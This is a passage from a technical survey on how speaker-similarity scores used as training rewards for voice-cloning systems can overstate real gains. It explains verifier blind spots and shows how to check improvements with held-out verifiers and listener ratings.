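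Speech systems show related failures. *RAWD-TTS* (2026) describes a voice-cloning system trained with rewards for both recognition accuracy and speaker similarity. Between updates 1,300 and 2,000, both rewards were still rising on the training batches. On the benchmark, the similarity score rose from 0.736 to 0.743, but the word error rate also rose, from 2.41% to 2.82%. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which training on a pronunciation reward alone produced severely elongated speech. A penalty for moving away from the starting model largely suppressed the elongation. Both cases show that optimising a speech score can lead to output that the score's designers did not want, though neither involved a speaker verifier's errors.

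Gradients make the search far more efficient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the $n$ values that represent a clip. A small change $\delta$ to those values alters the score by about $g \cdot \delta$. When $\delta$ points along the gradient, this equals $\lVert g \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, which is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical effect of a random change of the same size. For the ten-second clip of 25,600 values in the earlier example, $\sqrt{n}$ is 160. A change that follows the gradient can therefore be 160 times smaller than a random one and still move the score as much, so it may be too small to hear.

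Training with a speaker-consistency loss uses only part of this power. It updates weights that the generator uses for every voice and sentence, so it can't tailor a separate change to each clip, as an attacker could. The other training losses also penalise output that strays from real speech. But sharing weights wouldn't prevent the generator from learning a pattern that raises the score for most voices, and the other losses might not prevent it either if the pattern were faint enough.

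### Voice features that verifiers miss

The sources of $e$, which we have so far treated as a single number, determine what a system can gain by exploiting it. Carbonneau and colleagues investigated these sources by trying to predict 11 measured features of a recording from its speaker embedding alone. They tested seven verifiers, using 42 speakers from the ARCTIC and L2-ARCTIC datasets and 1,172 from LibriSpeech. They used lasso, a form of linear regression that discards unhelpful inputs, and chose its settings by testing on speakers it had not been fitted to. A non-linear method gave comparable results.

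The embeddings mainly captured average pitch and three measures of voice quality: breathiness or hoarseness, irregularity in the vibration of the vocal folds, and the balance between low and high frequencies. They carried little information about speaking rate, the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, or how much pitch and loudness vary. The older x-vector model captured a wider range of features than newer models that are better at verification.

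A verifier is trained to tell speakers apart, and if timbre and pitch are enough to do that, its training loss is small whether or not it also uses rhythm. Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features*, tested whether verifiers use rhythm by shuffling the short time slices of each recording, which destroys rhythm and melody but keeps the sound of each slice. On TIMIT, a set of clean studio recordings, a recurrent network trained and tested on normal speech had an equal error rate of 3.53%, and the same design trained and tested on shuffled speech had a rate of 3.54%.

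The result was different on VoxCeleb, whose recordings are noisier and more varied. There the best network's EER rose from 2.39% to about 6.6% when Neururer and colleagues shuffled both the training and the test speech. Verifiers can therefore use timing to some extent when the task is hard enough.

Rhythm helps to identify people. Fujita, Ando and Ijima (2024), in *Speech Rhythm-Based Speaker Embeddings Extraction from Phonemes and Phoneme Duration*, trained a network that received only the sequence of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the duration of each. It reached an equal error rate of 15.2% on 60 Japanese speakers it had not trained on, without access to timbre or pitch. Some of that success probably came from the text, because a version that received the phonemes without durations also did better than chance, though not as well as the version with both.

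A clone with the right timbre and the wrong rhythm can therefore score well, and training on SIM does little to correct the rhythm. How serious this error seems depends on the listener. Carbonneau and colleagues note that people who don't know a speaker find speaking habits like rhythm hard to judge. A stranger in a listening test may accept a clone that the speaker's family would reject at once.

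### Measuring rhythm with U3D

Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure for this missing part, the Unit Duration Distribution Distance, or U3D. It takes three steps:

1. HuBERT, a network pre-trained on unlabelled speech, converts the recordings into short sound units. A clustering method then sorts the units into groups that roughly match types of sound, such as vowels, fricatives and silence.
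2. The method divides each recording into segments belonging to these groups and records how long each segment lasts. This gives a distribution of durations for each group.
3. For each group, it computes the Wasserstein distance between the durations in generated and real speech. This is the average amount by which durations would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The final figure is the average over groups.

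Two people can produce the same number of syllables per minute and still differ in which sounds they stretch and where they pause, so speaking rate alone would be too coarse a measure. To check that U3D detects such differences, Carbonneau and colleagues compared real speakers. Two random halves of one person's recordings had an average distance of 2.15. The distance was 18.40 between a speaker and the person with the most similar syllable rate, and 21.53 between random pairs.

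Pauses dominate these averages. For speakers with similar syllable rates, silence has a distance of 71.9, while no other group exceeds 12. Without silence, the averages are 1.4 for the same person and 7.7 for speakers matched on syllable rate, so the method still separates the two cases. The test shows that U3D can distinguish speakers by their timing, but it didn't include listeners' ratings, so it doesn't show how large a U3D difference must be before people notice it.

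### Gains from copying the recording conditions

Verifiers also respond to features of a recording that have nothing to do with the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues' tests of duration, noise and frequency balance, cited earlier as a reason to match the audio before scoring, also show which errors the verifiers share. The table gives each verifier's EER for telling apart two sets of recordings of the same person, so an ideal verifier would score 50% throughout.

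| Verifier | Short vs long | Moderate noise | Heavy noise | Treble boosted | Treble reduced | Treble reduced, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 34% | 34% | 5% | 47% | 38% | 50% |
| ResNet-TDNN | 35% | 32% | 4% | 48% | 41% | 50% |
| WavLM + ECAPA-TDNN | 32% | 33% | 5% | 45% | 37% | 49% |
| WavLM-large + ECAPA-TDNN | 33% | 38% | 10% | 43% | 32% | 45% |
| WavLM + x-vector | 39% | 36% | 6% | 48% | 44% | 50% |
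| x-vector | 30% | 21% | 1% | 47% | 28% | 49% |
| Resemblyzer | 34% | 15% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 50% |

Moderate noise here means the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and heavy noise means they have equal power. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, moderate noise lowered ECAPA-TDNN's average score by about 0.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to the EER of 34%, and heavy noise lowered it by about 3.3.

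The correction in the last column is simple. It compares the average power of the real and altered recordings at each frequency and applies a filter that removes the difference:

$$|G(f)|^2 = \frac{S_{\mathrm{real}}(f)}{S_{\mathrm{altered}}(f)}$$

Here $S$ is the power at frequency $f$ and $G$ is the filter's response. The correction brought six of the seven verifiers back to 49% or 50%, and WavLM-large to 45%.

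If a mismatch in recording conditions lowers the score, a system can raise its score by reproducing the reference's conditions. Suppose two systems copy a voice equally well from a reference recording with hiss and muffled sound. One produces clean speech, while the other reproduces the hiss and muffling. The second will usually get the higher SIM. During training with a similarity reward, all candidates for a prompt are compared with the same reference recording, so those that copy its recording conditions will tend to get higher rewards. Over many updates, the generator can learn to do this for any reference.

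Researchers can remove this advantage by giving the system a noisy prompt and scoring its output against the clean original. If the system copies the noise, that lowers its score. *An Investigation of Noise Robustness for Flow-Matching-Based Zero-Shot TTS* (2024) uses this design with two verifiers. The design needs a clean original, so it works when the researcher adds the noise but not when the only recording of the speaker is noisy.

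Some researchers regard the recording conditions as part of what a clone should reproduce. Participants in the *VoiceStar* (2025) listening test were told to judge similarity on "voice timbre, accent, speaking style, and recording condition". Copied hiss would count towards $q$ under those instructions, but it would count as error for someone restoring an old recording. Evaluators have to decide whether recording conditions count before they can say how much of a gain is real.

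### Metric gaming without intent

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

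The score can rise more than the likeness without anyone trying to cheat, although people often call this metric gaming. In the best-of-eight example, the generator produces its usual clips, the verifier scores them as it always does, and a rule keeps the clip with the highest score. This alone makes 64% of the gain error. The developers may also be acting in good faith. According to the *TTS-1 Technical Report*, Inworld took its finished models' very high similarity scores on 1,100 sentences as a sign of robust voice cloning, even though the same measure had served as a reward.

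*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, from a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, and three of them fit this setting without any intent:

- Regressional: the score is an imperfect measure of likeness, so selecting on it also selects for error. This is the model above.
- Extremal: optimisation produces output outside the range in which the score and the likeness go together.
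- Causal: the score responds to something that usually accompanies a match but doesn't cause one. Matching background noise is a likely example, since two recordings from the same session usually contain the same speaker.

The remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, does involve active manipulation of the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to do this, and the speech results described here can be explained without it.

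How bad the outcome gets depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same model, a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If large errors are common enough, and more common than equally large values of the goal, that correlation turns negative, and pushing the measure higher makes the goal worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds a similar difference in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Optimisation still brings substantial real gains when large errors are rare and independent of the goal, but when they are common, the reward can climb with almost no real gain.

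These results concern measures without an upper limit, whereas SIM can't exceed 1. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, which is closer to voice cloning, the goal has a ceiling and the errors follow an exponential distribution. The goal then levels off while the measure keeps rising. Likeness also has a ceiling, since a clone can't sound more like a person than that person does. But none of these papers measured the errors of speaker verifiers, so it's unclear how closely the mathematics applies.

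### Three explanations for a higher score

A rise in SIM can include real improvement, blind spots that many verifiers share, and errors peculiar to one verifier. If $e$ is the sum of a shared error and an independent error peculiar to one verifier, the gain from selection is divided among likeness and the two errors in proportion to their variances. If shared blind spots account for three quarters of the error variance in the best-of-eight example, the gain of 0.071 consists of 0.026 of likeness, 0.034 of shared error and 0.011 of error peculiar to verifier A.

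Some errors are peculiar to one verifier. In Carbonneau and colleagues' results, boosting the treble lowered Resemblyzer's EER to 7%, while the EERs of the other six verifiers stayed between 43% and 48%. A system trained with Resemblyzer could therefore raise its SIM under that verifier a good deal by matching the treble of the reference recording more closely, but the same change would have only a small effect under the other six.

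Most or all of the verifiers tested share weaknesses in handling noise, duration and rhythm. Similar training is a plausible cause. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of verifier with seven different losses. They found that the choice of loss affected how well scores followed listeners' judgments far more than verification accuracy did. Verifiers with different architectures may therefore make the same mistakes if trained with the same loss, so a second verifier may confirm a gain that listeners would not hear.

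When the score overstates a real improvement, the system still deserves credit, and dismissing the whole gain would be as mistaken as accepting the full figure. DMOSpeech is probably an example, since listeners' similarity ratings rose along with its partly circular SIM.

### The verifier as a useful teacher

One can reasonably argue that these worries are exaggerated. A verifier has learned from thousands of speakers which features distinguish voices, and timbre and pitch range are a large part of what people hear as likeness. A generator's ordinary loss penalises every deviation from the real recording, whether or not it affects the speaker's identity, and a verifier adds a further penalty for deviations that do. In the model, selection raises likeness whenever the candidates differ in likeness at all, and a developer who wants a better product may not mind that the score exaggerates the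 improvement.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, provide some of the better evidence for this view. They trained the sound-rendering part of CosyVoice 3 with rewards for similarity, intelligibility and predicted audio quality, using ERes2Net as the training verifier. On the Mandarin Seed-TTS test set, the ERes2Net score rose from 0.830 to 0.859. The score from a WavLM-based verifier that was not used in the reward rose almost as much, from 0.777 to 0.804. In paired comparisons of 30 samples per language, ten native speakers also preferred the timbre of the trained version in both Mandarin and English. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training did not exploit the reward model.

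The listeners' preference suggests that the gain was not all error, and the WavLM result makes it unlikely that most of it was specific to ERes2Net. But the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Before training, the clones already scored higher than real recordings of the same speakers, which score 0.775 with ERes2Net and 0.755 with WavLM. As with Seed-TTS, the extra points may come from a closer match to the style and background of the reference recording. Training also raised predicted audio quality from 3.35 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, which could have affected both the verifiers' scores and the listeners' preference.

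Wang and colleagues found that training on a single reward often raised that reward but worsened other measures. *RAWD-TTS* reports the same for similarity. With only the speaker reward, its model reached a similarity score of 0.763, but the word error rate rose to 3.34%, compared with 2.41% for the best model trained on both rewards. The extra word errors don't make the gain in likeness any less real, but SIM doesn't measure them.

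Training on a verifier is easiest to justify when clones still vary widely in how closely they resemble the target speaker, as in the top row of the table for the best-of-eight model. It is harder to justify for systems that already score above real speech, because the remaining differences in likeness are probably small. For those systems, a further rise in SIM should count as a closer voice only if listeners' judgments support it.

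## Checking a gain with a held-out verifier

The easiest way to check a gain in the training verifier's score is to rescore the same clips with a held-out verifier, which takes no listeners and very little computing. If the generated voice is closer to the target speaker's, both scores should rise, but a gain that came from errors peculiar to the training verifier should mostly disappear in the held-out score. However, the two verifiers can make the same errors, and then both scores rise even though the voice is hardly any closer.

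The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two or more held-out verifiers that differ from the training verifier in architecture, training data and pretrained base.
2. Generate speech with the system before and after optimisation, from the same reference recordings and sentences, and score both versions with every verifier.
3. Score real recordings under the same settings, and use them to put the gains on a common scale.
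4. Compare the held-out gains with the gain under the training verifier.

### Choosing a verifier that can disagree

Whether a verifier is held out depends on the system being evaluated. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* describes a reward based on WavLM-large, whereas FlowTTS-GRPO takes its reward from ERes2Net. If a leaderboard scored both systems with WavLM-large, only TTS-1's result would be circular.

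Architecture is the easiest difference to check, but it may not matter much by itself. Kunešová and colleagues used three public verifiers with different designs: H/ASP (the encoder that comes with YourTTS), x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN. All three were trained on VoxCeleb2, and the last two also on VoxCeleb1. Their training data contains largely the same celebrities in the same kinds of interview, so they may have learned the same shortcuts. A shared pretrained base raises a similar concern, because an x-vector head and an ECAPA-TDNN head on top of WavLM both depend on what information WavLM keeps.

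The list should also include the verifier's training loss. Chen and colleagues compared verifiers trained with different losses by checking how well their similarity rankings matched ratings from 13 listeners on 16,905 pairs of different speakers. An ECAPA-TDNN verifier trained with AAM-softmax, a common margin loss, reached a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the listeners. The same network trained with an angular prototypical loss, which compares a recording with the speaker's other recordings, reached 0.41. Both had an equal error rate of 1.47%.

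Across all 35 combinations of network and loss, the correlation between equal error rate (EER) and agreement with listeners was 0.07. Four publicly released verifiers also had low EERs but agreed poorly with listeners. The lowest EER is therefore a poor basis for choosing a held-out verifier, but choosing the highest would be no better. When Chen and colleagues reduced one verifier's embedding from 192 numbers to 3, its agreement with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but EERs at that size were between 13% and 37%. Such a verifier captures broad likeness between different people but often confuses one person with another. The test also left out same-speaker pairs, which are closer to the comparison between a good clone and its target speaker, so it doesn't show which verifier ranks good clones best.

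Resemblyzer is a reasonable held-out verifier for a system rewarded with a WavLM-based verifier. It has a different architecture and no WavLM base, and its GE2E loss compares recordings with one another. However, it is very sensitive to frequency balance, so the audio needs equalising first.

### Putting the gains on one scale

A gain of 0.03 can be large for one verifier and small for another. Dividing by the distance between the two real-speech anchors gives a fairer comparison:

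$$G = \frac{\mathrm{SIM}_{\mathrm{after}} - \mathrm{SIM}_{\mathrm{before}}}{\mathrm{SIM}_{\mathrm{same}} - \mathrm{SIM}_{\mathrm{different}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{SIM}_{\mathrm{same}}$ and $\mathrm{SIM}_{\mathrm{different}}$ are the same-speaker and different-speaker anchors. Suppose verifier A has anchors of 0.78 and 0.18, and its score rises from 0.76 to 0.80. The gain is $0.04/0.60$, or 6.7% of the range between the anchors. A held-out verifier B has anchors of 0.50 and 0.10, and its score rises from 0.42 to 0.45. B's raw gain is smaller than A's, but it is a larger share of the range, at $0.03/0.40$, or 7.5%.

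This works best when scores lie between the anchors. Above the same-speaker anchor, it isn't clear what another 5% of the range would mean, because the clone is already closer to the reference recording than the speaker's own second recording is.

Using the same prompts before and after also makes the estimate of the gain more precise. The standard error of the average gain is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If 1,000 prompts gave a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would be 0.0016, and a gain of 0.004, like the one in English for Seed-TTS, would be two and a half standard errors from zero. A gain of that size would probably be a real change in the score, but it wouldn't show whether the voice is closer.

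*Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) uses real recordings in a similar way, running three speech recognisers on the original human recording of each sentence as well as on the synthetic versions. This helps separate the recognisers' own mistakes from the speech generator's.

### Early uses of a separate verifier

The idea of a separate verifier is older than similarity rewards. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described a generator that takes as input a speaker embedding from a verifier trained on 18,000 speakers. To avoid results that held only in that embedding space, they trained a second verifier for evaluation, on 28 million recordings from 113,000 speakers. Both verifiers had the same architecture, so the independence came from the training data.

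They used the new verifier to test whether synthetic speech matched the right person among 21 real speakers. They compared five versions of the system, whose input verifiers were trained on 1,200 to 18,000 speakers. As the number of training speakers grew, the EER (lower is better) fell from 16.60% to 5.08%, and listeners' similarity ratings rose from 2.23 to 3.03 out of 5. The five versions ranked in the same order on both measures.

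In another pair of results from the same paper, however, the held-out verifier ranked two generators in the opposite order from listeners, even though it had been trained on 113,000 speakers. One generator was trained on VCTK, a dataset of mostly British speakers, and the other on LibriSpeech, which is mostly American. On new VCTK speakers, the LibriSpeech generator had the better EER, 6.26% against 10.46%, but listeners gave the VCTK generator the higher rating, 3.28 against 2.77. Accent is a likely reason. Raters' comments showed that the system sometimes produced the wrong accent and that they rated it lower for this, while accent may have affected the verifier's scores less.

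In *Pretraining Strategies, Waveform Model Choice, and Acoustic Configurations* (2020), Cooper, Wang and colleagues gave their generator embeddings from one kind of verifier and scored its output with x-vectors, so that the measure wouldn't depend on how the system had represented speakers during training. The scores had a correlation of 0.89 with listeners' similarity ratings. Average scores were 0.98 for real speech passed through a vocoder, between 0.77 and 0.82 for speakers seen in training, and between 0.42 and 0.58 for new speakers. If all of these entered the calculation, much of the correlation came from the large differences between conditions. An evaluator checking a gain of 0.03, however, needs to know how well the score ranks systems that are nearly equal.

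Neither study trained the generator on a verifier's score, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did in *Building Bilingual and Code-Switched Voice Conversion with Limited Training Data*. Their system changes the voice in an existing recording and keeps the words. They added a speaker-consistency loss computed with ECAPA-TDNN, then scored the output with a different verifier, ResNet34-SE. They noted that Cai and colleagues had used one verifier for both training and scoring, and warned that this "can easily lead to overfitting".

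The held-out score rose substantially, to an average near 0.7 in every condition, but twelve listeners heard no clear improvement. Their similarity ratings went up when the source and target speakers used different languages and down in the other conditions. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss did not seem to affect the listening results. The listeners heard only 8 or 16 clips per condition, so the test could have missed a small improvement. The two verifiers differed in architecture, but both were trained on Mandarin data, apparently the same dataset, so they may share some errors.

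Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *SIG-VC*, came closer to the full procedure. Their voice-conversion system used ECAPA-TDNN both as its speaker encoder and in a loss. Because they expected ECAPA-TDNN to give the system a high score as a result, they added a separate ResNet34-based verifier. They also plotted scores for real same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. The system beat an earlier one, AGAIN-VC, under both verifiers and in the ratings of 17 listeners. But AGAIN-VC has a different design, so the comparison can't show how much the loss contributed. Measuring that would have required a version of their system trained without the loss.

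Related work has since started to report scores from the training verifier, a separate verifier and human listeners together. *S2SCORE* (2026) trains a network to predict speaker similarity in translated speech from WavLM scores, then compares its predictions with WavLM scores, ECAPA-TDNN scores and listener ratings. The average rank correlation with listeners was 0.862 over five language pairs.

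### Does a system do best on its own verifier?

If training on a verifier mainly exploited its errors, each system should score best under the verifier it was trained with. An experiment by Kunešová and colleagues partly tests this. They trained three versions of YourTTS on Czech speech, each with a different verifier supplying both the input embedding and the speaker-consistency loss. Each system then spoke 21 sentences in the voices of 24 people from radio broadcasts. The table gives the average cosine distance to real recordings of the target speaker (lower is better) and the ratings of 23 listeners on a scale from 0 to 100.

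| | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | TitaNet | Resemblyzer | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System trained with H/ASP | 0.524 | 0.674 | 0.438 | 0.231 | 47.3 |
| System trained with ECAPA-TDNN | 0.533 | 0.649 | 0.494 | 0.237 | 42.6 |
| System trained with x-vector | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.254 | 41.0 |
| Real speech, most similar other speaker | 0.593 | 0.386 | 0.591 | 0.241 | |
| Real speech, average other speaker | 0.814 | 0.573 | 0.849 | 0.346 | |

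Neither the ECAPA-TDNN system nor the x-vector system comes first on its own verifier. The ECAPA-TDNN system scores slightly below the H/ASP system under ECAPA-TDNN, and the x-vector system comes last under x-vector. The H/ASP system cannot be tested this way because H/ASP was not used to score any of the output. ECAPA-TDNN, TitaNet and Resemblyzer all rank the systems in the same order as the listeners did, so a partly circular score gave the right ranking in this experiment.

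However, a system can have an advantage under the verifier it was trained on that is too small to change the rankings. Differences between systems can be compared across verifiers by expressing them as a percentage of each verifier's gap between the most similar other speaker and the average other speaker. The x-vector system trails the H/ASP system by 78% of this gap under ECAPA-TDNN, 73% under TitaNet and 22% under Resemblyzer, but by only 4% under x-vector. Training on x-vector may have reduced the system's deficit under that verifier alone.

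It could also mean that the x-vector score is not very informative for these clips. Under that verifier, all three systems' voices are further from their targets than the average stranger's voice is, which is hard to believe. The score may reflect something that all the synthetic speech has in common, such as the sound of the home recordings used for training. The ECAPA-TDNN system also provides little evidence that systems have an advantage under their own verifiers. It trails by 4% under its own verifier, and by 6% and 22% under Resemblyzer and TitaNet.

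Kunešová and colleagues pooled all four verifiers in their significance test, including the two used in training. TitaNet and Resemblyzer were held out for all three systems, so a test on those two alone would have been cleaner.

### When the verifiers share errors

The error model from the best-of-eight example shows how far a held-out score can mislead. Let verifier B be held-out, with the score $s_B = q + e_B$. Suppose its errors are as large as verifier A's, and the two sets of errors have correlation $\rho$. Keeping the candidate that verifier A scores highest raises verifier B's score by an average of

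$$\Delta s_B = c\,\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from likeness and the second from shared error. With the earlier values of 0.03 for $\sigma_q$, 0.04 for $\sigma_e$ and 1.42 for $c$, and a correlation of 0.5, the gain measured with verifier B is $1.42 \times (0.0009 + 0.0008)/0.05 = 0.048$. This is nearly double the real gain in likeness, which is 0.026.

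| Correlation of errors, $\rho$ | Gain under A | Gain under held-out B | Real gain | B's gain as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.026 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 100% |

An evaluator who saw gains of 0.071 and 0.048 might well conclude that two thirds of the improvement was real, when the true figure is 36%. If $r$ is the ratio of the held-out gain to the training verifier's gain, the real share is

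$$p = \frac{r - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

The ratio alone therefore isn't enough to determine how much of the gain is real. With a ratio of 0.68, 68% of the gain is real if the errors are independent, but almost none is if their correlation is close to 0.68.

Adding more verifiers of the same kind doesn't solve this. If five held-out verifiers each have an error correlation of 0.5 with verifier A, each will show a gain of about 0.048, and so will their average. It makes more sense to look at the lowest gain on a common scale, which in the model is the closest to the real gain because shared errors can only raise a held-out gain. The exception is a verifier that misses the improved feature and so shows too small a gain, as most would if training fixed a speaker's rhythm.

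Before training, an evaluator can estimate how much verifier B's score should rise for each point that verifier A's rises. The system generates several candidates per prompt, and both verifiers score them. The slope of B's scores against A's within each prompt is the expected ratio. In the example, with a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 0.68. If training produces a much lower ratio, it has probably exploited errors in verifier A that ordinary candidates don't show. A matching ratio doesn't prove that the gain is real, because errors shared by both verifiers also contribute to the slope.

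#### Evidence from speech recognisers

The best direct evidence that gains look larger when the selecting and grading models are related comes from speech recognisers. In *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, Yu and Kang (2026) used the cloning system F5-TTS to generate three candidates for each of 1,127 English sentences. They transcribed the candidates with a recogniser, kept the one with the fewest errors, and graded it with other recognisers. For each grader, they reported the gain from this selection as a share of the gain from choosing that grader's best candidate every time.

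| Recogniser that chose the clip | Graded by Whisper | Graded by wav2vec 2.0 | Graded by HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 7.9% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Distil-Whisper, small | 0.0% | 6.8% | 22.6% |
| Distil-Whisper, large | 26.0% | 18.2% | 27.1% |

Distil-Whisper is a family of smaller models distilled from Whisper. Under the Whisper grader, the large Distil-Whisper model recovered 3.3 times as much as wav2vec 2.0. Under the wav2vec 2.0 grader, wav2vec 2.0 recovered 1.4 times as much as the large Distil-Whisper model. The two scored equally under the HuBERT grader. Yu and Kang put the advantage of sharing a family with the grader at a factor of two to three, which is generous given ratios of 3.3 and 1.4. The small Distil-Whisper model doesn't fit the pattern, since it recovered nothing under the Whisper grader.

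These percentages also rest on small differences. The initial word error rate was about 2%, and the best choice under Whisper lowered it by 0.16 to 0.18 percentage points. But the large model's advantage remained with ten candidates per sentence. Its choices then cut the error rate by 16.5% when measured with Whisper, 12.5% with HuBERT and 5% with wav2vec 2.0. For the same audio, the gain measured with Whisper was therefore about three times the gain measured with wav2vec 2.0.

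Yu and Kang then found that recognisers with similar internal representations don't agree more. Two Whisper models had almost identical representations, yet their error rates over 13 selection methods had a correlation of −0.52. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had much less similar representations, and their error rates had a correlation of 0.94. The −0.52 may be distorted, because one of the two Whisper models had also chosen some of the clips. These results suggest choosing a held-out speaker verifier by its training history and actual scores instead of its internal representations. The experiment tested word recognition, so its numbers don't transfer to speaker similarity, but the mechanism isn't specific to words.

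#### Agreement among speaker verifiers

Different speaker verifiers can give conflicting results. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how cloning systems represent queer and transgender voices, compares similarity scores between two groups of speakers for six systems. For one system, ZONOS, the first group scored significantly higher with ECAPA-TDNN and significantly lower with TitaNet, while ReDimNet showed no significant difference. The three verifiers led to the same conclusion for only two of the six systems. A single held-out verifier can therefore get even the direction of a difference wrong, and an evaluator who has only one couldn't tell.

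Agreement among verifiers can also mislead, because they may all miss a difference that listeners hear. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They measured each clone's distance from the original with five verifiers, then subtracted the average distance between the speaker's own recordings. After this adjustment, no verifier showed a reliable difference between the two groups. Yet 67 listeners rated the accented clones as less similar to their originals than the standard clones were to theirs. The listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers, which suggests that cloning had weakened the accents.

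The apparent blind spot shared by all five verifiers may come from the adjustment, which the researchers applied to the verifiers' distances but not to the listeners' ratings. Listeners never rated two real recordings of the same speaker, so their ratings had no matching adjustment. Before the adjustment, all five verifiers put the accented clones further from their originals than the other clones, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Under ECAPA-TDNN, for instance, the distances were 0.491 and 0.416. The verifiers may have detected some of the accent problem, which then disappeared when the researchers allowed for the greater natural variation in accented speech. The study does show that the choice of real-speech anchor can change the conclusion for every verifier at once.

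### Testing the FlowTTS-GRPO result

The most complete recent use of a held-out verifier is the FlowTTS-GRPO experiment by Wang and colleagues. Besides CosyVoice 3, they trained F5-TTS, which generates speech from text without a language model. The next table shows scores on the Seed-TTS test set before and after training. The last column is the held-out gain divided by the rewarded gain.

| | ERes2Net (rewarded) | WavLM (held-out) | Ratio of gains |
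|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3, Mandarin | 0.830 → 0.859 | 0.777 → 0.804 | 0.93 |
| CosyVoice 3, English | 0.770 → 0.818 | 0.701 → 0.743 | 0.88 |
| CosyVoice 3, hard Mandarin | 0.808 → 0.844 | 0.757 → 0.792 | 0.97 |
| F5-TTS, Mandarin | 0.796 → 0.827 | 0.760 → 0.777 | 0.55 |
| F5-TTS, English | 0.753 → 0.790 | 0.677 → 0.705 | 0.76 |
| F5-TTS, hard Mandarin | 0.759 → 0.791 | 0.730 → 0.741 | 0.34 |
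| Real speech, Mandarin | 0.775 | 0.755 | |
| Real speech, English | 0.742 | 0.734 | |

The English and hard Mandarin results for CosyVoice 3 support Wang and colleagues' claim that training did not exploit the reward model. On a second test set, both scores rose in all nine languages, although the training data contained only Chinese and English. The ratio of the two gains there ranged from 0.81 to 1.05. The 200 validation sentences used to choose the final checkpoint came from the test set, which is a small flaw, but the choice depended on intelligibility and did not involve WavLM.

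For F5-TTS, the held-out gain was about half the rewarded gain in Mandarin and about a third on the hard sentences. The paper doesn't report different-speaker scores, so neither system's gains can be put on the common scale. But the same two verifiers scored both systems, so a difference in scale can't easily explain why the ratio is 0.93 for CosyVoice 3 and 0.55 for F5-TTS. A larger share of the F5-TTS gain was probably specific to ERes2Net. F5-TTS trained for only 1,289 steps, compared with 9,545 for CosyVoice 3, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

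With these ratios, the formula's result depends heavily on how correlated the two verifiers' errors are. If the verifiers had equal scales and error sizes and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, about 86% of the CosyVoice 3 gain in Mandarin would be real, but only about 10% of the F5-TTS gain. With a correlation of 0.9, the CosyVoice 3 figure would fall to about 31%.

A correlation that high is somewhat doubtful. In the model, the ratio can't be lower than the correlation unless likeness falls, and F5-TTS had a ratio of 0.34 on the hard sentences. If the correlation were also at most 0.34 for CosyVoice 3, at least 89% of its gain would be real. But the correlation may depend on the system. F5-TTS could have learned quirks of ERes2Net while CosyVoice 3 learned something that wrongly raises both verifiers' scores.

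#### Scores above real speech

Verifiers may well share the error of scoring generated speech above real speech. In Mandarin, CosyVoice 3 already scored above real speech before training. In English, its WavLM score was 0.701 before training, below the 0.734 for real speech, and rose to 0.743 after training.

Scoring higher than real speech is not in itself a sign of reward hacking, because several systems listed without reinforcement learning also do so in the same Mandarin results. CosyVoice 2 scores 0.806 under ERes2Net, against 0.775 for real speech. MaskGCT scores 0.774 under WavLM, against 0.755 for real speech, but falls below real speech under ERes2Net, at 0.752.

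As with Seed-TTS, the extra points may come from copying the mood and background of the reference recording along with the voice. *FlexiVoice* (2026) offers evidence that such copying raises WavLM scores. Its developers trained a system to speak with a requested emotion and found that a WavLM similarity reward conflicted with the emotion reward. They concluded that the WavLM embedding reflects pitch and emotion as well as timbre. A reward based on a same-or-different decision from another verifier, CAM++, caused less conflict and gave better results.

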